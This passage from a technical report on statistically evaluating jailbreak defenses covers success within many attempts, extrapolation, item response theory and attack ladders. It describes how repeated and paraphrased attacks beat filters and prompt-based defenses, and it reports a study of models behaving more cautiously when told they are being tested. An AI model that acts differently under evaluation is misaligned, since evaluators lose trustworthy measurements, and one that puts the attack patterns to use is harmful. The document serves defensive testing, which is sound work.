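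A common shortcut is to put the observed rate s/M into the simple formula for each goal. That gives 26.3% in the same example, which is slightly too low. The error is much worse when k is larger than M, because a goal with no successes in 100 attempts is treated as unbreakable however many attempts are made.

Averaging p over the goals before applying the formula is a different mistake, which makes the result too high. Suppose that attacks succeed half the time on 10 of 100 goals and never on the other 90. The average p is 5%, for which the formula gives 99.4% within 100 attempts. The true figure is 10%, because repeated successes on the same goal count only once. Opus 4.5's results show the same effect. Its attack success rate of 4.7% at one attempt would rise to 38% at ten and 99% at 100 if every goal were equally hard, but the reported rates are 33.6% and 63.0%.

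### Two models that tie at 100 attempts

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Depth, Not Breadth*, made 100 attempts at each of 100 HarmBench goals. Their main attack disguised each request as a code-completion task. One of the defenses was SAGE, an added instruction that tells the model to check the request for harm before answering. The last column shows what the simple formula would give for 100 attempts if applied to the averaged rate:

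| Model with SAGE | Refusal rate | ASR per attempt | Within 10 | Within 100 | Formula on averaged rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 31.8% | 4.69% | 27.9% | 67% | 99% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 68.7% | 3.16% | 12.8% | 22% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 96.3% | 1.77% | 9.9% | 22% | 83% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 97.3% | 0.22% | 2.1% | 15% | 20% |

Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen have refusal rates 28 points apart, but both have an attack success rate (ASR) of 22% within 100 attempts. Their ASRs differ by 2.9 points with ten attempts, and Llama-3.3-70B's is nearly twice Qwen's with one. When k, the number of attempts allowed, equals the number stored, a goal the attack achieved once counts as much as one it achieved fifty times. The score at 100 attempts therefore doesn't show that the attack typically succeeded 8 times on the goals it broke with Llama-3.3-70B and 5 times on those it broke with Qwen.

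Even a score of 22% is at its ceiling for part of the test. An attacker who achieves a goal on more than about 3% of attempts will almost certainly achieve it at least once in 100, so only harder goals can still raise the score.

This tie is a good illustration but weak evidence about the two models. The 95% intervals for their per-attempt rates overlap (1.5% to 5.1% for Llama and 0.8% to 2.9% for Qwen), so even the difference at smaller budgets could be due to chance. The models no longer tied in a new round after Zhang and colleagues corrected a mistake in their attack template, with 25 goals broken for Llama-3.3-70B and 17 for Qwen.

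### A defense that stops 99.8% of attempts

In the corrected round, SAGE on Gemma stopped 99.8% of individual attempts and lost 12 of the 100 goals. A filter, LlamaGuard-3-8B, stopped only 95.6% of attempts but lost 10 goals. (Attacks that got past the filter count as stopped if Gemma then refused them.) Out of 10,000 attempts, 23 succeeded against SAGE, about two for each lost goal, compared with 444 against the filter, about 44 for each lost goal.

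The successes spread differently because the filter nearly always gives the same verdict on the same prompt, so an attacker gains little by repeating a blocked one. With SAGE, the model writes a new assessment on each attempt, and any of them can be wrong. Zhang and colleagues tested this by setting the model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, to zero. The number of goals lost fell from 12 to 0 with SAGE, from 10 to 9 with the filter, and from 97 to 74 with no defense.

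The difference between 12 and 10 lost goals means very little by itself, and Zhang and colleagues say they cannot rank the two defenses from their sample. An exact paired test would give a p-value of at least 0.5, regardless of how many lost goals the two defenses had in common. When the researchers repeated a similar test of SAGE on Gemma with another random seed and different hardware, the number of lost goals fell from 15 to 8.

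But the near-tie does show that SAGE's advantage on single attempts didn't carry over to 100 attempts. On single attempts, SAGE let through about one nineteenth as many attacks as the filter. If that ratio had held, attackers with 100 attempts would have achieved about half a goal against SAGE on average, instead of 12. So someone who expects persistent attackers shouldn't choose SAGE for its 99.8% per-attempt score, though the results don't show that the filter is better.

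### Checking that the attempts differ

Zhang and colleagues found a serious error in their own earlier tests. The code-completion attack always produced the same prompt for a given goal, and the model ran at temperature zero with a fixed seed, so the hundred attempts at each goal were one attempt repeated, with small variations caused by the server. Reading the stored responses didn't reveal the problem because each one looked normal.

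The per-attempt ASR was still a valid measure of a single attempt, but the rate within 100 attempts no longer described an attacker who makes 100 different attempts. If the attempts were exact copies, the curve would be flat, and the defense would appear to withstand a persistent attacker even though nobody had tested that. The researchers set the temperature to 1 for both of their attacks and reran everything.

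They recommend counting the distinct responses to each goal, taking the median over goals, and dividing it by the number of attempts. After the repair, this ratio was between 0.97 and 1.00 in the main tests. A low ratio is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove there is an error, because a properly working filter that returns a standard refusal will produce many identical responses.

A high value doesn't prove that the attempts are independent either. A model can word the same refusal in a hundred ways, and different prompts may fail for the same reason. Zhang and colleagues compared two attacks that each used about 100 distinct prompts per goal, one altering characters and the other paraphrasing the request. A filter based on the WildGuard classifier let at least one prompt through for 93 goals with altered characters and 67 with paraphrases. With LlamaGuard, the counts were 53 with altered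 characters and 86 with paraphrases. An attacker's number of real chances therefore depends on whether the variations matter to the particular defense.

The assumption also breaks when an attacker learns from earlier failures. The fiftieth attempt may be far more likely to succeed than the first, so a random selection of k attempts doesn't represent the first k. Kazdan and colleagues exclude such attacks from their method. A tester can still use the method by counting each complete adaptive attack as one attempt, as Kaur does.

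Judge errors also accumulate over repeated attempts. If a judge independently marks 2% of failed attacks as successes, a perfect defense will have a measured ASR of 87% within 100 attempts. Zhang and colleagues scored one set of responses from a defended Gemma with two judges. The per-attempt ASR was 1.9% with one judge and 18.2% with the other, and within 100 attempts the rates were 41% and 99%. Before reporting a high ASR within many attempts, the tester should read the apparent successes for each goal until one proves real or none are left.

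### Predicting more attempts than the test made

The stored attempts determine the curve only up to M attempts. To extend it, the tester has to assume something about the goals on which every attempt has failed so far.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that the goals' success probabilities follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. They estimate its shape from the number of successes at each goal. If n is the number of attempts made and N the number of interest, then for large n

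1 − ASR within N = (1 − ASR within n) × (n/N)^α

where α describes the distribution near zero. A smaller α means more very hard goals and a slower rise. If the ASR within 100 attempts is 80% and α is 0.4, the method predicts 92% within 1,000.

Feng and colleagues tested this on 159 HarmBench goals with 12 combinations of attack, model and judge. When they used 100 attempts to predict the ASR at 1,000, the predictions were wrong by 1.7 points on average, compared with 12.0 for the shortcut that uses each goal's observed rate. The largest average error for any combination was 6 points. However, the true ASR was never below 72%, and in half of the combinations it was above 97%, which left little room to overestimate it. The results therefore don't show how well the method works for strong defenses, where the ASR is near the floor.

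Zhang and colleagues tried a variant that also allowed some goals to be unbreakable. It fit their existing data poorly, predicting 55.3% for Llama-3.1-8B within 100 attempts when the measured figure was 67%. They drew no conclusions about larger budgets. Anyone who extrapolates should check the model against existing data in the same way or, better, fit it to the first 20 attempts and test its predictions for the rest.

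An older approach fits a straight line to the logarithm of the score against the logarithm of k. Kazdan and colleagues object that ordinary regression is unsuitable here because the points all come from the same attempts and have unequal errors. The line may also fit only at small k, because a few very hard goals can determine the shape of the curve at large k. They recommend fitting the beta distribution directly to the counts and making more attempts on the hardest goals, which provide the information about large k.

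*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) argues that the slope keeps changing as attempts accumulate, so there is no fixed straight line. It instead proposes a five-parameter model in which goal difficulty roughly follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. Fitted to up to 100 altered versions of each prompt, this model predicted the share of unbroken goals at up to 10,000 versions to within a factor of about 1.2. The beta method was off by factors of 1.7 and 1.9 on the two AI models tested. But the fit used 300 responses to each altered prompt, far more data than 100 attempts, and both AI models were small.

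Two of Biroli's findings limit any such forecast. In a test with 400 goals, the end of the curve depends on the single hardest goal, and its shape there is weak evidence about goals outside the dataset. The results also depend heavily on the judge. One judge flagged 4.4% of responses as unsafe and another 0.3%, and in a blind human check only 14% of the responses flagged by the first judge were harmful. Biroli's model extrapolated well with either judge, but it forecasts the judge's verdicts, which may not match actual harm.

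Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast something slightly different, namely what happens when a model receives many different queries instead of repeated tries at the same goals. For each test query, they measure the probability p that the model's response shows the unwanted behavior. This can be far below 1% and still be measurable, because the developer can often calculate the probability of a particular output directly. The method then has three steps:

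1. Convert each probability to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
2. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of queries above it.
3. Extend the line to the share of interest, such as one query in 100,000.

Suppose the worst query in 100 has a p of 0.01% and the worst in 1,000 has 0.1%. On this line, −ln p shrinks by a quarter with every tenfold increase in queries, so the forecast for the worst in 100,000 is about 2%. A developer could use such forecasts to compare two defenses that have had no failures.

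The errors are large, though. Jones and colleagues tested requests about dangerous chemical and biological substances on four models, using samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to make forecasts for 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast for the worst query was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed by much more. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model. Errors of this size would hide all but a very large difference between two defenses.

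The method also assumes that future queries come from the same distribution as the test queries and that attackers do not adapt. Jones and colleagues tested extrapolations of at most three orders of magnitude. They expect it to work for billions of queries, but that is still an assumption.

### Reporting the whole curve

The ranking of defenses can depend on k, so a report should give the success rate for every k from 1 to M, usually with k on a logarithmic axis. It should also include an interval at each point, calculated by resampling the goals, and if possible the number of successes for each goal, so that readers can calculate the rates and intervals themselves. Developers differ in what they report. VentureBeat compared safety documents from four companies and found that Anthropic gave results at 1, 10 and 100 attempts for Claude Opus 4.8, while OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5.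 Google had published no prompt injection benchmark for its Gemini 3 models.

Even three points on the curve can change the picture. These are results from Zhang and colleagues for the code-completion attack on Llama-3.1-8B, before they corrected the template:

| Defense | Within 1 attempt | Within 10 | Within 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.9% | 87.8% | 95% |
| SemanticSmooth (paraphrases the request and takes a vote) | 32.5% | 78.5% | 93% |
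| WildGuard filter | 26.3% | 52.9% | 58% |
| SAGE | 4.7% | 27.9% | 67% |

SemanticSmooth stops about a third of the attacks that would otherwise succeed on a single attempt, but with 100 attempts, attackers achieve only two fewer goals than they would without it. The small difference at 100 attempts is partly a ceiling effect, but it is also the difference the defense would make against a persistent attacker.

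The curves for SAGE and the filter seem to cross between 10 and 100 attempts. The filter let the attack prompt through for only 60 of the 100 goals, so repeating that prompt could never succeed on more than about 60. Against SAGE, the attack had already succeeded on 67. The crossing isn't certain, because the corrected attack succeeded on only 61 and 59 goals against SAGE in two later rounds. The filter's limit also applies only to an attacker who keeps sending the same prompt. When Zhang and colleagues paraphrased the request before each attempt, the number of goals on which the attack got past another filter, LlamaGuard, rose from 13 to 57.

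When curves cross, neither defense is better overall, and an average over the curve would hide this. The tester should choose the number of attempts based on the expected use, preferably before seeing the results. A service that suspends accounts after a few blocked requests might compare defenses at five attempts, if new accounts are hard to get. For a model that people can download and attack on their own computers, even 1,000 attempts may be too few. The tester should then compare the defenses goal by goal at that number, using a paired test, and report the range in which the order reverses. If nobody knows how many tries attackers will make, the tester can conclude from the table only that SAGE is better for up to ten attempts and that the order at 100 is unsettled.

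The ranking of attacks can also change with the number of attempts. Feng and colleagues compared random changes to letters with a trained attack model on GPT-4.1-mini. The trained attack had the higher ASR with one attempt, but the random changes overtook it at 15 attempts. By 1,000 attempts, they had achieved about 93% of the goals, compared with 75% for the trained attack. A tester who chooses an attack by its single-attempt ASR may therefore choose the weaker one for a test that allows 100 attempts.

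## Estimating robustness with item response theory

A success rate weights every attack equally, however many attempts it allows, so a defense gets the same credit for stopping a crude request as for stopping an attack that beats most other defenses. Item response theory also takes into account which attacks each defense stopped. Psychologists developed it for exams, where it estimates each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty from the same answers. Here the defenses are the test-takers, the attacks are the questions, or items, and stopping an attack counts as a correct answer. The data form a response matrix, with a row for each defense, a column for each attack, and a 1 wherever the defense stopped the attack.

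### The one- and two-parameter models

The simplest item response model is the logistic curve from the start of the report, in which the chance of stopping an attack depends only on θ − b, the gap between the defense's robustness and the attack's difficulty. Statisticians call it the Rasch model, or the one-parameter model, because it describes each attack with one number. Adding the same number to every θ and every b leaves the predicted chances unchanged, so the analyst has to choose a zero point, usually the average robustness of the defenses.

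The two-parameter model gives each attack a second number, its discrimination a:

P(defense stops the attack) = 1 / (1 + e^−a(θ − b))

Discrimination, written a, is how sharply the attack separates weak defenses from strong ones. A defense whose robustness is one unit above the attack's difficulty stops the attack 57% of the time if a is 0.3, 73% if a is 1, and 88% if a is 2. When a is near zero, the result depends mostly on something other than robustness.

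Encoded attacks are likely to have this problem. Stanford AIMS Lab's *MHJ (Multi-turn Human Jailbreaks)* contains results for eight language models that received harmful requests in a word cipher. On a scale from 0 for a refusal to 2 for a full jailbreak, GPT-4o averaged 1.08 and the older GPT-3.5 averaged 0.21. GPT-3.5 probably failed to decode many of the requests, which made it look like the most robust of the eight. An attack that works better on stronger models has a negative a, but analysts often restrict a to positive values, which would hide the problem.

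### How much one attack reveals

A single result is useful for estimating θ if the chance of stopping the attack changes quickly with θ and the result doesn't vary much by luck. The slope of the curve is aP(1 − P) and the variance of one result is P(1 − P). Statisticians define the information in a result as the slope squared divided by the variance:

information = [aP(1 − P)]² / [P(1 − P)] = a²P(1 − P)

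The standard error of θ is 1 divided by the square root of the total information. For attacks with a = 1, this gives:

| Chance that the defense stops the attack | Information per attack | Attacks needed for a standard error of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 16 |
| 80% | 0.16 | 25 |
| 95% | 0.0475 | 85 |
| 99% | 0.0099 | 405 |
| 99.9% | 0.0010 | 4,005 |

An attack that the defense stops 95% of the time gives about a fifth as much information about the defense's robustness as one it stops half the time, and an attack it stops 99% of the time gives about a twenty-fifth as much. The same fractions apply to attacks that succeed 95% and 99% of the time.

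Because the formula squares a, an attack with a = 2 carries four times as much information as one with a = 1 when both match the defense's strength. But its curve flattens sooner, so when the defense is two units stronger than both attacks, the a = 2 attack carries only about two thirds as much information as the a = 1 attack. A test made of highly discriminating attacks can therefore saturate suddenly as defenses improve.

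### Defenses with the same total

Suppose five defenses each face 300 prompts, 100 of each of three kinds, and that earlier tests on many other defenses have already established a and b for each kind. The lower rows give the total and the estimates of θ, and the last two of them use an extra assumption about θ, called a prior:

| | a | b | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests stopped | 1 | −3 | 98 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
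| Scrambled requests stopped | 0.5 | −3 | 96 | 80 | 99 | 100 | 100 |
| Disguised requests stopped | 2 | 0 | 80 | 96 | 100 | 99 | 100 |
| Total stopped | | | 91.3% | 91.3% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 100% |
| θ without a prior | | | 0.77 | 1.31 | 6.23 | 3.65 | none |
| θ with a narrow prior | | | 0.76 | 1.27 | 2.89 | 2.55 | 3.03 |
| θ with a wide prior | | | 0.77 | 1.30 | 4.11 | 3.15 | 4.62 |

Without a prior, the estimate is the value of θ that makes the observed results most likely. To find it, we set the derivative of the log-likelihood to zero, which gives

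Σ a(x − P) = 0

where x is 1 for a stopped attack and 0 for a successful one, and the sum runs over all the attacks.

In the one-parameter model, every attack has the same a, so the equation holds when the number of attacks stopped equals the number expected at θ. The expected number always rises with θ, so each total corresponds to exactly one estimate. Two defenses with equal totals on the same attacks therefore always get equal estimates, whichever attacks beat them. A would tie with B, and C with D, even in a larger set of defenses with the same totals.

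The two-parameter model weights each stopped attack by its discrimination parameter, a. A's weighted total is 306 and B's is 330, so B gets the higher estimate. The estimates differ by 0.54, with a standard error of about 0.22, which is reasonable evidence of a difference if the prompts are independent and the item parameters are right. But B scores higher only because a disguised request counts four times as much as a scrambled one. A buyer who mostly expected scrambled requests would do better with A. *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025), a position paper, warns that people can easily misread such differences unless the evaluator states the definition of ability behind them.

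Without a prior, the estimates for C and D are 2.58 units apart, and the standard error of that difference is about 2.2. One prompt got through each, and their results differ only in which prompt it was. The estimates therefore don't show that either is stronger.

The one-parameter model is more useful when defenses have faced different attacks. If one defense stops 80% of prompts with a difficulty of −1 and another stops 80% of prompts with a difficulty of 1.5, their raw rates are equal, but their robustness estimates are 0.39 and 2.89. The difficulties must be on the same scale, so some defenses have to face both sets of attacks, or some attacks have to appear in both sets.

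### Defenses that stop everything

Defense E has no finite estimate without a prior. Every x is 1, so the equation holds only if P is exactly 1, a value the curve never reaches. The same problem affected 22 of the 192 agents in the Stanford lab's results for *Terminal-Bench*, a test of AI agents on command-line tasks. Each got the same result on every task, so its fitted value is at the edge of the scale.

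A prior is an assumption about which values of θ are plausible before any results come in. With a normal prior centered on zero, the equation becomes

Σ a(x − P) = θ / (standard deviation of the prior)²

The right-hand side pulls the estimate toward zero, more strongly the further the estimate is from zero. The narrow prior in the table has a standard deviation of 1 and the wide one a standard deviation of 2. The estimates for A and B hardly change between the two priors, because 300 prompts of suitable difficulty outweigh either one. The estimate for E rises from 3.03 with the narrow prior to 4.62 with the wide one.

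The prior can even decide how two defenses rank when the data give no reason to prefer either order. Suppose a sixth defense, F, has faced only ten plain requests and stopped them all. With the narrow prior, F gets 0.34 and ranks below A, at 0.76. With the wide prior, F gets 0.84 and ranks above A, at 0.77.

It's safer to treat a perfect score as a censored observation and report a lower bound on θ, as with zero successes on the raw scale. E would have less than a 5% chance of stopping all 300 prompts if its θ were below about 4.1. The bound for F is only −1.9, because stopping ten plain requests shows little about robustness. E's estimate of 3.03 looks too low by this standard, since a defense of that strength would stop all 300 prompts only about once in 200 tests. Two defenses that stop everything on the same test get the same estimate and bound whatever the prior, so only other attacks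 can separate them.

Attacks can have the same problem. If every defense stops an attack, or none does, its difficulty has no finite estimate. If an attack beats every defense below some level of θ and none above it, its discrimination has no finite estimate, because a steeper curve always fits better. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) notes that items with nearly constant results can make standard fitting software fail.

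### Two large studies of safety benchmarks

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) fitted the two-parameter model to responses from 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks with 5,255 items in total. The benchmarks covered harmful requests, truthfulness, and over-refusal (refusing legitimate requests). Removing unanswered items and those with the same result for every model left 5,067 items.

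Fitted discriminations varied roughly tenfold within each benchmark, and statistical tests rejected the one-parameter model on all eight. The one-parameter model still scored better on seven under a common criterion that penalizes extra parameters heavily. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues discounted this result because the model assumes equal discriminations, which contradicts the spread they found. They are probably right about the spread, but the result is still a reason for caution about estimating hundreds of discriminations from fewer than 200 models.

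They also tried a third parameter, which sets a minimum chance of passing an item. It improved the fit on only one benchmark, HarmBench, possibly because the judge passed some harmful responses. In a two-parameter fit, such errors would distort the estimated properties of the attacks.

A fitted IRT model can also flag suspicious results. The researchers told AI models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible, either on every item or only on some. They looked for improbable patterns, such as failing easy items but passing hard ones. With a false alarm rate of 10%, this caught at least 90% of the runs with selective caution, but only 35% of those with uniform caution. Uniform caution raised θ by a median of 1.69, which at a = 1 would raise a refusal rate from 50% to 84%. The resulting pattern looks like that of an ordinary, stronger model, so the researchers needed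 earlier estimates for the same model to catch most of these runs. A tester who sees a new defense for the first time has no earlier estimates and could mistake caution during the test for robustness.

In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) make the stronger claim that the method still separates models whose raw scores saturate. On the Anthropic Red Team benchmark of 1,000 human-written attacks, 67 of 77 models gave safe responses more than 95% of the time, so their attack success rates (ASRs) were near the floor. The θ estimates for these 67 models ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. Spagliardi and colleagues note that models with raw scores of 0.957 and 0.999 can have θ estimates nearly five units apart.

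Those two scores correspond to 43 unsafe responses and 1, so the raw counts already differ clearly. Their log-odds differ by 3.8, so most of the wide spread in θ probably comes from the change of scale, although θ here isn't in exactly the same units. The rankings by θ and by raw score also correlated at 0.97 or higher on every benchmark.

For models with only one or two failures, the estimates have the same weakness as those for C and D. The study used a prior with a standard deviation of 1, which pulls an estimate of 6.06 toward zero about five times as hard as one of 1.19, so the spacing at the top depends heavily on the choice of prior. The method may still find real differences among the 67, but identifying them would require a standard error for each gap. Stanford's AIMS Lab, which publishes a version of the same *Anthropic Red Team* data with 81 models, marks the benchmark as saturated.

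Both studies also use the fitted parameters to choose short sets of items for later tests, and this use of the method saves the most work.

### Whether a few defenses are enough

These two studies had dozens of language models, but a typical comparison of defenses has between three and twelve. Public data are often just as limited, though Stanford AIMS Lab's *Measurement Data Bank* contains 92.1 million item-level responses from 781 AI systems on 270 benchmarks. Fitting an item response model requires item-level data, and *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that developers should routinely publish them.

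The lab's *JailbreakBench* matrix has 2,001 items but only 10 test-takers. It covers five jailbreak methods and keeps different judges' verdicts separate, so an analyst can check whether θ depends on the judge. The lab's matrix for *h4rm3l*, a program that builds jailbreaks by combining simple text changes, has 48 items and 6 test-takers. A 1 in this matrix means that the attack succeeded, so an analyst has to reverse the scores before a higher θ means a stronger defense.

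In the one-parameter model, no result carries more than 0.25 units of information. This sets a lower limit on the standard errors, which is 2/√(number of defenses) for an attack's difficulty and 2/√(number of attacks) for a defense's robustness. *XSTest*, included here for comparison, tests whether language models can tell harmless prompts from dangerous ones that look similar:

| Response matrix | Test-takers | Items | Best standard error for b | Best standard error for θ |
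|---|---|---|---|---|
| h4rm3l | 6 | 48 | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| JailbreakBench | 10 | 2,001 | 0.63 | 0.04 |
| XSTest | 81 | 450 | 0.22 | 0.09 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 81 | 995 | 0.22 | 0.06 |

With six defenses, the estimate of an attack's difficulty is uncertain by about 1.6 units in each direction at the 95% level, even if the attack beats exactly half of them. More prompts would make the estimates of θ more precise, but not those of b. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* reports the same pattern in simulations, where extra items made the ability estimates more accurate but generally did little to improve the item parameter estimates.

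Discrimination is even harder to estimate. Suppose six defenses are spaced one unit apart, and an attack with a = 1 has a difficulty in the middle of their range. There is a 55% chance that the attack will beat every defense below some point in the robustness ranking and none above it. In that case, the best-fitting a is infinite, although the true value is 1. A prior would make the estimate finite, but the estimate would then mostly reflect the prior.

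Discrimination estimates can mislead even with a much larger group of models. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models into two halves of fewer than a hundred each, picked the 25 AdvBench items with the highest discrimination in one half, and checked them in the other. The items kept only 28% of their discrimination, or 68% when the priors discouraged extreme values. Much of the top items' apparent advantage was still due to luck.

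Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, tested the problem more systematically. They simulated results under 18,000 conditions, using item parameters and ability distributions from six language model benchmarks, and compared four ways of fitting item response models. One was a neural network method that Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Benchmarks?*, had applied to 41,871 items from 11 benchmarks. The classical methods could become impractical on large benchmarks, while the faster ones could give unreliable rankings and item parameters when there were few language models or their abilities didn't follow a bell curve. Comparisons near the ASR floor often have both of these last two problems, because there are few defenses and most of them cluster at one end.

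*The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. With only 8 to 12 systems and 4 to 8 items, item response theory recovered the true ranking more accurately than simple averaging when each system had faced a different mix of easy and hard items. But these small examples, including one about cyberattacks, use data simulated from the two-parameter model itself. They show that the method can work on few systems when its assumptions hold, but not how often those assumptions hold for real attacks.

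Analysts might hope to make up for missing defenses by repeating each attack. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (Takayama and Shimizu, 2026) examines a version of this idea. Its fractional-response model accepts values between 0 and 1 as well as yes-or-no results. The fraction can be the probability that a language model assigns to the correct answer on a multiple-choice test, and the method can also use the number of successes in several tries. For defenses, a natural equivalent would be the share of repeated attempts that each defense stops.

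In their simulations, fractional results carried noticeably more information than yes-or-no results. Adding 50 test-takers with fractional results to 100 with yes-or-no results reduced the errors in the item parameters slightly more than adding another 100 with yes-or-no results. This assumes that fractions vary less than yes-or-no results. The errors still shrank only with the square root of the number of test-takers, which repetition doesn't increase. Repeating each attack a hundred times on six defenses removes noise from each cell of the matrix, but the sample still contains only six defenses.

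Combining data from several sources adds test-takers but can shift the estimates. Takayama and Shimizu merged two public leaderboards for the general knowledge test MMLU, for a total of 6,544 model entries. For the 22 models on both, the leaderboard with yes-or-no scores tended to produce a higher θ than the one with fractional scores. Much of the gap seems to come from how each leaderboard turns a model's preferences into a score. Pooling safety results from laboratories with different judges is likely to cause similar shifts, which testers can measure only if the sets of results share some defenses.

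The number of entries can also exaggerate the number of independent test-takers. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) used 1,000 leaderboard models, but only 869 were distinct, and they came from just 50 combinations of model family and size. Item difficulties estimated separately from two random halves of the models had a correlation of 0.992, but close relatives in both halves probably raised that figure. Five filters built on the same guard model would similarly not be independent test-takers in a comparison of defenses.

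An analyst with few defenses to compare can assume that the difficulties come from a common bell curve and estimate only its width, rather than each difficulty separately. *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025) did this for jailbreak attempts, with a fixed effect for each language model and a random effect for each prompt. The prompt effects had a standard deviation of 1.92 in the log-odds of success. If an average prompt succeeded half the time, prompts one standard deviation above and below it would succeed 87% and 13% of the time. This approach still accounts for the variation between prompts, and it suits small comparisons better than the two-parameter model.

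Researchers can also get around the shortage by taking a and b from a large public study and estimating only θ for the new defenses, as the worked example did. But Spagliardi and colleagues warn that item parameters depend on the group of models used to estimate them. Both large studies tested mainly chat models without added defenses, so their parameters may be wrong for filters or layered systems.

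### Near-duplicate attacks

Standard item response models assume that the results of different attacks are independent once θ is known. Prompts built from the same template violate this assumption. If a defense is specifically weak against that template, it fails on many of those prompts together, and the standard errors are too small.

Suppose that the 100 prompts of each kind in the worked example came from ten templates with ten prompts each, and that results within a template had a correlation of 0.3. The earlier correction for groups of similar trials would cut the effective number of prompts by a factor of 3.7. The standard error of the difference between A and B would rise from 0.22 to about 0.43, so the difference of 0.54 would no longer be significant.

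Duplicates can also distort the weights. If a large share of a test's prompts use one template, the estimated θ shifts toward measuring resistance to that template. Those prompts then appear highly discriminating because their results correlate with a θ estimated largely from the same prompts. An analyst can reduce the problem by giving each template its own random effect, or by treating each template as one item and recording the share of its prompts that the defense stopped. Both methods require knowing which prompts are related, so the dataset should record each prompt's template.

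### More than one kind of robustness

A single θ implies that the defenses rank in the same order on every attack, apart from chance. For any attack with a positive a, the curve rises with θ, so the stronger defense is more likely to stop it. An analyst can check whether the rankings match before fitting the model.

Some of the earlier results clearly fail the check. In the Vicuna experiment on layered safeguards, the guard model did far better than the system prompt against the genetic search but worse against the attacker that rewrote its own prompts. Both gaps are too large to be chance, and no choice of θ, a and b would reproduce the reversal. If an analyst fits the item response model anyway, the ranking will depend mainly on how many attacks of each type the test contains.

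Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found the same problem across benchmarks. A single factor explained 47% of the variation in the models' abilities, and three factors, which they call refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explained 77%. The models' abilities on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, two benchmarks of harmful requests, had a correlation of 0.89, so one θ may be enough for both. Both abilities had strong negative correlations with the ability to answer harmless requests that look harmful. A test that pools these harmless requests with the two benchmarks would partly cancel out the trait it is supposed to measure.

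The usual solution is a multidimensional model, in which each defense has several values of θ and each attack has a weight for each value, but this requires much more data. The version Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted as a check had up to about 25,000 parameters for 134 models. Different criteria gave different numbers of dimensions, and the researchers are confident only that there are at least two. With ten defenses, it is more practical to estimate a separate θ for each type of attack and report the estimates side by side.

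Defenses with equal robustness estimates may fail on different attacks. Among 8,911 pairs of models in that study, a 40-item test couldn't distinguish 41 pairs on any of the eight benchmarks. The two models in these pairs still had different results on a median of 1,052 items. Anyone combining two defenses would need to compare their results on individual attacks, because the estimates don't show these differences.

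### Attacks whose difficulty depends on the defense

A static attack's difficulty can vary from one defense to another, even though every defense receives the same text. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found that different attacks worked best on different models. A one-shot persuasion attack succeeded 7.63% of the time against Fable 5.1, nearly as often as a full search, but 3.00% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 0.42% against Fable 5. Maple and colleagues also caution that the relative strength of different kinds of attack depends on the model and the benchmark, so the average ASRs they report (35.7% for role-play and template attacks, and between 12.0% and 14.9% for encoding attacks and several other kinds) can't serve as difficulties for every defense.

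The two-parameter model allows some variation of this sort. Two attacks with different discriminations have curves that cross once, so one can be more effective against weak defenses and the other against strong ones. The model can't explain an order that reverses more than once as θ rises, or one that differs between defenses of equal strength. Psychologists look for such cases by fitting the item parameters separately in two groups, such as men and women, and checking whether any item is harder for one group at the same ability. A safety tester could do the same with filters and trained models, if there were enough of each. The tester could then give any attack whose difficulty differs between the groups a separate difficulty for each, and use the remaining attacks to put both groups on the same scale. With only a few defenses in each group, though, the tester might detect only very large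 differences.

Adaptive attacks are a more serious challenge, because the text changes with the defense. Pooling the final prompts as if every defense had faced the same items would be a mistake, since a prompt written to beat one defense is likely to be unusually hard for that defense. The analyst can instead treat the whole attack procedure as the item, for example "a language model with ten rounds to revise its attack", and record whether it succeeded on each goal. The item's difficulty then describes the attacker's method and budget. This works if the procedure is equally well suited to all the defenses. If the attacker understands one defense much better than the others, that defense will get a lower θ for the same strength, and the analyst can't tell from the response matrix alone whether the defense was weak or the attacker was well prepared.

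## Matching the difficulty of attacks to the defenses

Testers learn the most about a defense from attacks that have roughly an even chance of succeeding. If every defense in a comparison stops nearly all attacks or almost none, the tester needs attacks of a different difficulty. The simplest method is to run several known attacks of different strengths, and the most formal is to have an algorithm choose each attack from a collection calibrated for difficulty.

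### Attack ladders

An attack ladder is a series of attacks, ordered from weak to strong, that the tester runs on every defense. On the logistic curve, three defenses with robustness (θ) of 1, 3 and 5 would have these attack success rates (ASRs):

| Difficulty of the attack (b) | θ = 1 | θ = 3 | θ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 4.7% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| 0 | 27% | 4.7% | 0.7% |
| 2 | 73% | 27% | 4.7% |
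| 4 | 95% | 73% | 27% |

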